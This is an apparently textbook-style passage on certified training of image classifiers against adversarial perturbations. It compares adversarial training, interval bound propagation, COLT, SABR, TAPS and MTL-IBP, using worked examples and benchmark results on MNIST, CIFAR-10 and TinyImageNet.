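Write L\* for the exact worst-case loss, L_adv for the loss at an attacked input, which adversarial training minimises, and L_ver for the loss computed from sound bounds, which certified training minimises. Then, as the first section explained,

L_adv ≤ L\* ≤ L_ver.

The methods that currently give the most certificates mix the two estimates, because each estimate has a weakness that the other lacks.

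### The loss surface of adversarial training

The exact worst-case loss is continuous in the weights but has kinks. Suppose the margin is wx and x ranges from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The worst-case margin is then w − ε|w|. As w rises past 0, the worst input switches from 1 + ε to 1 − ε, and the slope drops from 1 + ε to 1 − ε. The worst-case margin is still continuous there because both inputs give a margin of 0 at w = 0.

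*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the kinks in general to such switches of the worst input. The kinks get sharper as the radius grows (in the example, the slopes differ by 2ε) and make stochastic gradient descent harder.

The smoothness of the adversarial training loss also depends on the kind of perturbation. For linear regression, *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) finds that the loss has a kink wherever any weight is 0 if the attack is bounded in the maximum norm, but only where all weights are 0 if it is bounded in the Euclidean norm. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) also reports larger smooth regions for Euclidean attacks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* reports that the loss surface is even rougher for attacks that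 may change only a few pixels.

These results describe the exact maximum. A real attack may stop at a different input, and then the loss used in training can jump. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step: it moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss at the original image. Let the original input be 0, the radius 1 and the margin

2 + wx − 3 ReLU(x − 1/2).

At x = 0 the margin has slope w. If w = −0.01, FGSM moves to x = 1, where the margin reaches its true minimum of 0.49. If w = 0.01, it moves to x = −1, where the margin is 1.99, although the true minimum is 0.51, still at x = 1. Changing w from −0.01 to 0.01 barely changes the exact worst-case loss, but it lowers the loss under the FGSM attack from 0.48 to 0.13.

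Random starting points reduce this error in PGD but do not remove it. At w = 0.01, PGD with small steps reaches x = 1 only from starting points above 1/2, which make up a quarter of the interval, so ten restarts all miss the worst input about 6% of the time. Adversarial training can therefore have jumps in its loss even though it uses no abstraction.

### Why attacks alone yield few certificates

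After adversarial training, the MNIST network from the first section had 91.0% accuracy under attack but at most 11.9% certified accuracy. With certified training instead, certified accuracy was 69.8% to 86.8%.

The earlier example with two cancelling units shows what the attacked loss leaves out. Give both units a weight w ≥ 0, so that for x in [−1, 1] the margin is

ReLU(x) + 1 + w ReLU(x + 3) − w ReLU(x + 3).

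The true worst-case margin is 1 for every w, while IBP's lower bound is 1 + 2w − 4w = 1 − 2w. The attacked loss doesn't depend on w, so adversarial training doesn't push w down and may leave a robust network that IBP cannot certify.

DeepPoly loses precision at unstable ReLUs, which the loss on adversarial examples doesn't directly penalise. Unstable ReLUs are also hard for complete verifiers, which may have to split each one into two cases. In *CTBENCH*, a comparison of certified training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a seven-layer convolutional network (CNN7) against PGD on MNIST with a perturbation radius of 0.3. Its accuracy under attack was 93.83%, but a complete verifier certified none of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are a small sample, and a network with 25% certifiable images would give the same result about one time in 18, but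 even 25% is far below 93.83%.

*CTBENCH* also estimated the share of unstable neurons by sampling inputs around each test image. Adversarial training lowered this share compared with ordinary training, and certified training lowered it further. On MNIST at radius 0.1, a network trained with IBP had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training.

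### How IBP training tightens its bounds

IBP training does shrink w in the last example, because the IBP loss, ln(1 + exp(2w − 1)), falls as w falls. Gradient descent therefore removes the cancelling pair without changing the function. In a real network, IBP training tends to shrink useful weights too.

In their analysis of IBP training, Mao and colleagues measure the effect by a network's propagation tightness, the width of the smallest interval that contains the network's outputs divided by the width of the IBP interval. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. In the earlier ten-layer example, IBP's half-width was 4⁵ε and the true half-width was 2⁵ε, so the tightness is 1/32.

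Randomly initialised networks have very loose interval bounds. For two linear layers with 500 units between them, the ratio of the expected width of the tightest possible bounds to that of the bounds from interval propagation is about 0.056. This ratio shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of hidden units, and exponentially with depth. Rescaling the weights doesn't change it, because both widths change by the same factor.

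For linear networks, Mao and colleagues split the IBP loss into the loss at radius 0 and the extra loss that the radius causes. They prove that a small gradient step on the extra loss cannot reduce tightness, the ratio of the true width to the IBP width, if changing the weights has a sufficiently smaller relative effect on the true width than on the IBP width. In experiments on ReLU networks, IBP training raised the tightness of a small CIFAR-10 network as high as 0.98.

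Suppose two layers have no zero weights and their product is a d × d matrix. If they meet the earlier condition for exact IBP bounds, only 2d − 1 of the signs in that matrix can be chosen freely. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 signs out of 100. The next table shows the downside of tightness for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. COLT and SABR are explained below. IBP-R trains on attacks and uses IBP bounds only as a weak regulariser.

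| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness, 8/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | – | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

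(The accuracies of COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.)

At both radii, standard accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, IBP's higher tightness also reduces the number of images it certifies. IBP-R, with a tightness of 0.033, certifies 10.7 percentage points more than IBP. A complete verifier can make up for loose interval bounds at a small radius. At 8/255, the two methods with a tightness above 0.9 certify the most images.

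Wider networks ease the restriction somewhat. Mao and colleagues widened networks for several methods, datasets and radii, and certified accuracy rose in ten of eleven comparisons. With IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy on the training images rose with depth up to seven layers and then fell.

### Attacks on intermediate layers

COLT (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) trains a network in stages. Stage j freezes the first j layers and trains the rest of the network, g_j.

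1. For a training image x, compute a zonotope S_j(x) that contains every output of the frozen layers on the ball around x.
2. Use an attack to search S_j(x) for the point v with the highest loss.
3. Update the weights of g_j to lower the loss at v.
4. After enough updates, freeze one more layer and go to the next stage.

The loss that each stage tries to minimise is

max L(g_j(v), y), over all v in S_j(x).

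Stage 0 is ordinary adversarial training. Later stages also train on points in S_j(x) that no real input can produce, which prepares the remaining layers for the looseness of the zonotopes.

The frozen layers don't change, so S_j(x) stays fixed while the later weights are trained. The exact maximum loss over a fixed set is continuous in those weights, so within a stage the abstraction adds no jumps or high-degree quotients to this loss. COLT therefore avoids the difficulties of training directly on DeepZ bounds, although the attacked point can still switch. Its training loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on L\*, because the attack may miss the worst point in S_j(x).

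A drawback of training in stages is that the early layers can no longer adapt to the later ones. *TAPS* (2023) attributes its higher certified accuracy partly to training all layers together.

### A small box around an attacked point

SABR keeps IBP but applies it to a smaller region. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, start from the observation that most of IBP's looseness comes from the size of the box. They choose a ratio s between 0 and 1 and proceed as follows:

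1. Run PGD on the full ball of radius ε and take the input with the highest loss.
2. Pull that input back towards x until no pixel is further than (1 − s)ε from its original value. Call the result x′.
3. Compute the IBP loss on the ball of radius sε around x′.

The training loss is therefore L_SABR = L_IBP(x′, sε), the cross-entropy from IBP's margin bounds on the small ball. For example, with ε = 0.1 and s = 0.4, if the attack raises a pixel from 0.5 to 0.6, step 2 moves it back to 0.56, and the small ball covers the values from 0.52 to 0.60. The small ball always lies inside the original ball and contains the attacked input.

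Shrinking a box can reduce IBP's looseness more than proportionally. For example, if a ReLU's input is centred at −1, reducing the half-width from 3 to 1.5 shrinks the output range from [0, 2] to [0, 0.5], a quarter of its original width. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output width grows faster than the input width whenever a layer's inputs are more often negative than positive, and they observe such inputs in trained networks.

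SABR's loss covers only the small box, so it can be lower than L\*. It can also jump when the attacked point changes. In the FGSM example, the attacked point switches between 1 and −1 as w passes 0. With s = 0.4, the two small boxes are [0.2, 1] and [−1, −0.2], and IBP's margin bound jumps from 0.5 to 2, the same jump as in the attacked margin. With s = 0.8, the boxes overlap, and the bound jumps only from 0.5 to 1.7. At s = 1, SABR is identical to IBP and the bound does not jump.

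The right ratio depends on the radius. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 and found that lowering s from 1 improved both ordinary and certified accuracy until s reached about 0.4.

### Bounds first, attacks later

*TAPS* divides the network into two parts. IBP handles the first and an attack the second:

1. Pass the full ball through the first part with IBP. The result is a box Z.
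2. For each wrong class i, search Z for the point vᵢ at which the second part gives the smallest margin mᵢ of the correct class over class i.
3. Compute the loss ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ(vᵢ))), where the sum is over all wrong classes, and update both parts together.

TAPS runs a separate attack for each class, just as certification has to bound every margin. If the second part is empty, TAPS reduces to IBP.

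The two parts err in opposite directions, since IBP makes Z too large and the attack may miss the worst points in Z. With four layers of the earlier ten-layer example, the true output half-width is 4ε, but IBP gives 16ε. If IBP handles two layers and an ideal attack handles the other two, the result is 8ε. TAPS thus avoids the looseness IBP would add in the later layers, where the looseness has accumulated the most.

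The box Z moves continuously with the weights, but the attacked points in it can switch, so jumps are still possible. The training loss can be above or below L\*. A variant called STAPS starts with SABR's small box instead of the full ball, which reduces the regularisation further.

### A weighted sum of both losses

MTL-IBP is the simplest of these combinations. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, choose a number α between 0 and 1 and minimise

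L_MTL = (1 − α) L_adv + α L_IBP.

The cancelling pair above shows how the two terms divide the work. At w = 1, an attack finds the true worst-case margin of 1, so L_adv = ln(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.313. IBP's lower bound is −1, so L_IBP = ln(1 + e) ≈ 1.313. With α = 0.25, the weighted loss is

0.75 · 0.313 + 0.25 · 1.313 ≈ 0.563.

The first term doesn't depend on w. The second has a slope of about 0.37, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 lowers w to 0.63 and then to 0.35.

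| Weight w | True margin | IBP bound | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.563 |
| 0.63 | 1 | −0.27 | 0.444 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.374 |

After two steps, IBP can certify the network, even though its outputs haven't changed. Training on L_adv alone would have left w at 1.

In this example the weighted loss is above the true worst-case loss of 0.313, but it can also be below it. Suppose that for some other network and image the true worst-case margin is −0.5, IBP gives −1, and the lowest margin the attack finds is 3. The true loss is 0.974, but the weighted loss is 0.75 · 0.049 + 0.25 · 1.313 ≈ 0.365. A low training loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust.

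MTL-IBP scales down IBP's regularisation by the factor α and any jump in the attacked loss by the factor 1 − α. The IBP term adds no jumps because it is continuous in the weights.

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if a single parameter moves the loss continuously from L_adv to L_ver without decreasing it. SABR meets this definition, as do CC-IBP, which mixes the margins before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP, which mixes the logarithms of the losses. At w = 1 and α = 0.25, the CC-IBP loss is 0.474 and the Exp-IBP loss is 0.448. Neither loss can exceed the MTL-IBP loss at the same α, so both methods generally need a larger α for a similar effect.

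The best α varies widely. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, the values of α that gave the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy were near 0.5 at radius 8/255 but between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255. This agrees with the tightness results, in which a large radius required much stronger regularisation.

Choosing α so that the training loss matches L\* as closely as possible does not necessarily give the best trade-off. De Palma and colleagues tested this for MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and SABR on a CIFAR-10 validation set, approximating L\* with a complete verifier that ran for 15 seconds per margin. It was better for the training loss to be above L\* at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. The verifier's statistics cover only 100 images, but they are evidence against the explanation that these methods work because they estimate L\* accurately. The mixed loss has to produce a network that the verifier can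 handle, which is a different aim from matching L\*.

### Why the certificates remain sound

The robustness certificate comes from a sound verifier, whose bounds hold however the weights were trained. The certificate is therefore valid even though none of these training losses is a proof.

In the example where the attack missed the worst input, the true margin is −0.5. Any sound verifier returns a bound of at most −0.5, so it does not certify the input. Poor training can reduce the number of certified inputs, but it cannot cause false certificates, except through the rounding errors discussed earlier.

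The final check must cover the full ball. SABR's interval bounds on the small box do not certify the image at radius ε, and a margin from TAPS's attack on the second part is not a certificate. *CTBENCH* uses MN-BaB for the final check, the same complete verifier as in the smoothing experiments above. IBP would miss many certificates for networks trained with a small α or a small box, because its bounds on those networks are still loose and a stronger verifier is needed to tighten them.

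### Comparing the methods on one network

Published results are hard to compare because research groups use different training schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. De Palma and colleagues, for example, tuned on the evaluation images, which they describe as seemingly standard practice. *CTBENCH*, whose final version appeared in 2025, retrained the main methods on CNN7 with one code base. It also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer during training. The table gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

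| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | 99.11 / 98.47 | 98.74 / 93.64 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
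| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

Adding attacks to IBP training gives much higher accuracy at small radii on the two harder datasets. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 8.4 percentage points higher than IBP's, and its accuracy on unperturbed images is 11.3 points higher. On TinyImageNet, its certified accuracy is 7.9 points higher.

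At large radii, the combinations certify almost no more test images than IBP alone. The best method raises certified accuracy by 0.15 points (15 images) on MNIST at 0.3 and by 0.13 points (13 images) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Earlier publications reported larger gains partly because they compared new methods with a poorly tuned IBP. The combinations do improve ordinary accuracy at 8/255, by 5.8 points for MTL-IBP.

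*CTBENCH* also relates certified accuracy to propagation tightness. At the small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ranking by certified accuracy is the exact reverse of the ranking by tightness, and the best networks have a tightness close to 0. At the large radii there is no clear pattern, and networks with similar tightness can differ considerably in certified accuracy. Reducing regularisation therefore reliably improves certified accuracy only when the radius is small.

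The methods tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at 0.3, all six certified training methods in the comparison failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the failures were independent, there would probably be no such images. *CTBENCH* interprets this as a sign that some images are intrinsically difficult. Since all six methods use interval bounds in training, a shared weakness of IBP could also contribute.

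A different architecture can achieve higher certified accuracy at a large radius than any of these losses. De Palma and colleagues list a published result for SortNet, a network designed to be robust in the maximum norm, of 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 54.84%. At 2/255, however, SortNet's certified accuracy is only 56.94%, well below that of MTL-IBP.

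In 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* used multi-objective hyperparameter optimisation. This suits methods like MTL-IBP because their ordinary and certified accuracy depend strongly on one coefficient.

### Interval bounds as a defence against attacks

IBP bounds can also help an adversarially trained network resist attacks, whether or not anyone certifies it. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* for training with single-step attacks, which require much less computation than PGD.

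Such training can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network keeps its accuracy under the single-step attack but its accuracy under PGD falls to nearly 0. The FGSM example shows how this can happen. The margin there is 2 + wx − a ReLU(x − 1/2), with a = 3 and a small positive w. FGSM moves to x = −1, where the ReLU outputs 0, so the attacked loss doesn't depend on a and training doesn't correct the weakness at x = 1. IBP's lower bound is 2 − w − a/2, so adding an IBP term to the loss lowers a. Once a is below 4w, the point FGSM chooses, x = −1, is the worst input.

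De Palma and colleagues tested MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and a cheaper regulariser of their own, ForwAbs. ForwAbs adds to the attacked loss a multiple of the sum of the entries of

2ε |Wₙ| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| (1, …, 1).

The earlier upper limit on the width of IBP's output intervals ignores the ReLUs and is the same for every image, so one extra pass through the network is enough to compute it.

With FGSM on CIFAR-10, all three prevented the collapse at radii 8/255 and 24/255 in a deep network, PreActResNet18. On SVHN at 12/255, however, MTL-IBP caused catastrophic overfitting that did not occur without it. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the large IBP losses of deep networks. At initialisation, PreActResNet18 has an IBP loss more than 10¹⁰ times that of the shallower convolutional networks, which makes a weighted sum very hard to tune. Exp-IBP, which combines the logarithms of the losses, handles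 such values better.

A second experiment trained CNN7 for 160 epochs and measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. N-FGSM is FGSM with added noise, and PGD-5 and PGD-10 are PGD with five and ten steps. ForwAbs used N-FGSM for its attacks. The table shows means over five runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
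| N-FGSM | 37.76 | 7.13 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| ForwAbs | 37.92 | 17.61 | 14.39 | 4.31 |
| PGD-5 | 37.32 | 18.19 | 11.47 | 5.52 |
| PGD-10 | 40.14 | 21.13 | 15.14 | 6.15 |
| IBP | 29.43 | 21.72 | 16.73 | 3.78 |

At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, pure IBP training beats PGD-10 without using any attack, and interval bounds certify almost all images that withstand AutoAttack (16.56% of the test set). At 16/255, IBP leads by 0.6 points, which is within the uncertainty of the means. These accuracies are low, since guessing among ten classes would give 10%. On CIFAR-100, PGD remains ahead.

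At 8/255, PGD-10 is far ahead of IBP. In *CTBENCH*, the SABR network slightly outperforms the PGD network under attack at this radius, with 36.11% against 35.93%. This reflects a weak PGD baseline more than an advantage of certified training, since PGD-10 training reached 40.14% on the same type of network in the experiment above and EDAC reached 42.48% in *CTBENCH* itself. On CIFAR-10, the evidence that interval bounds can replace strong attacks in training is limited to radii so large that every method misclassifies most images.
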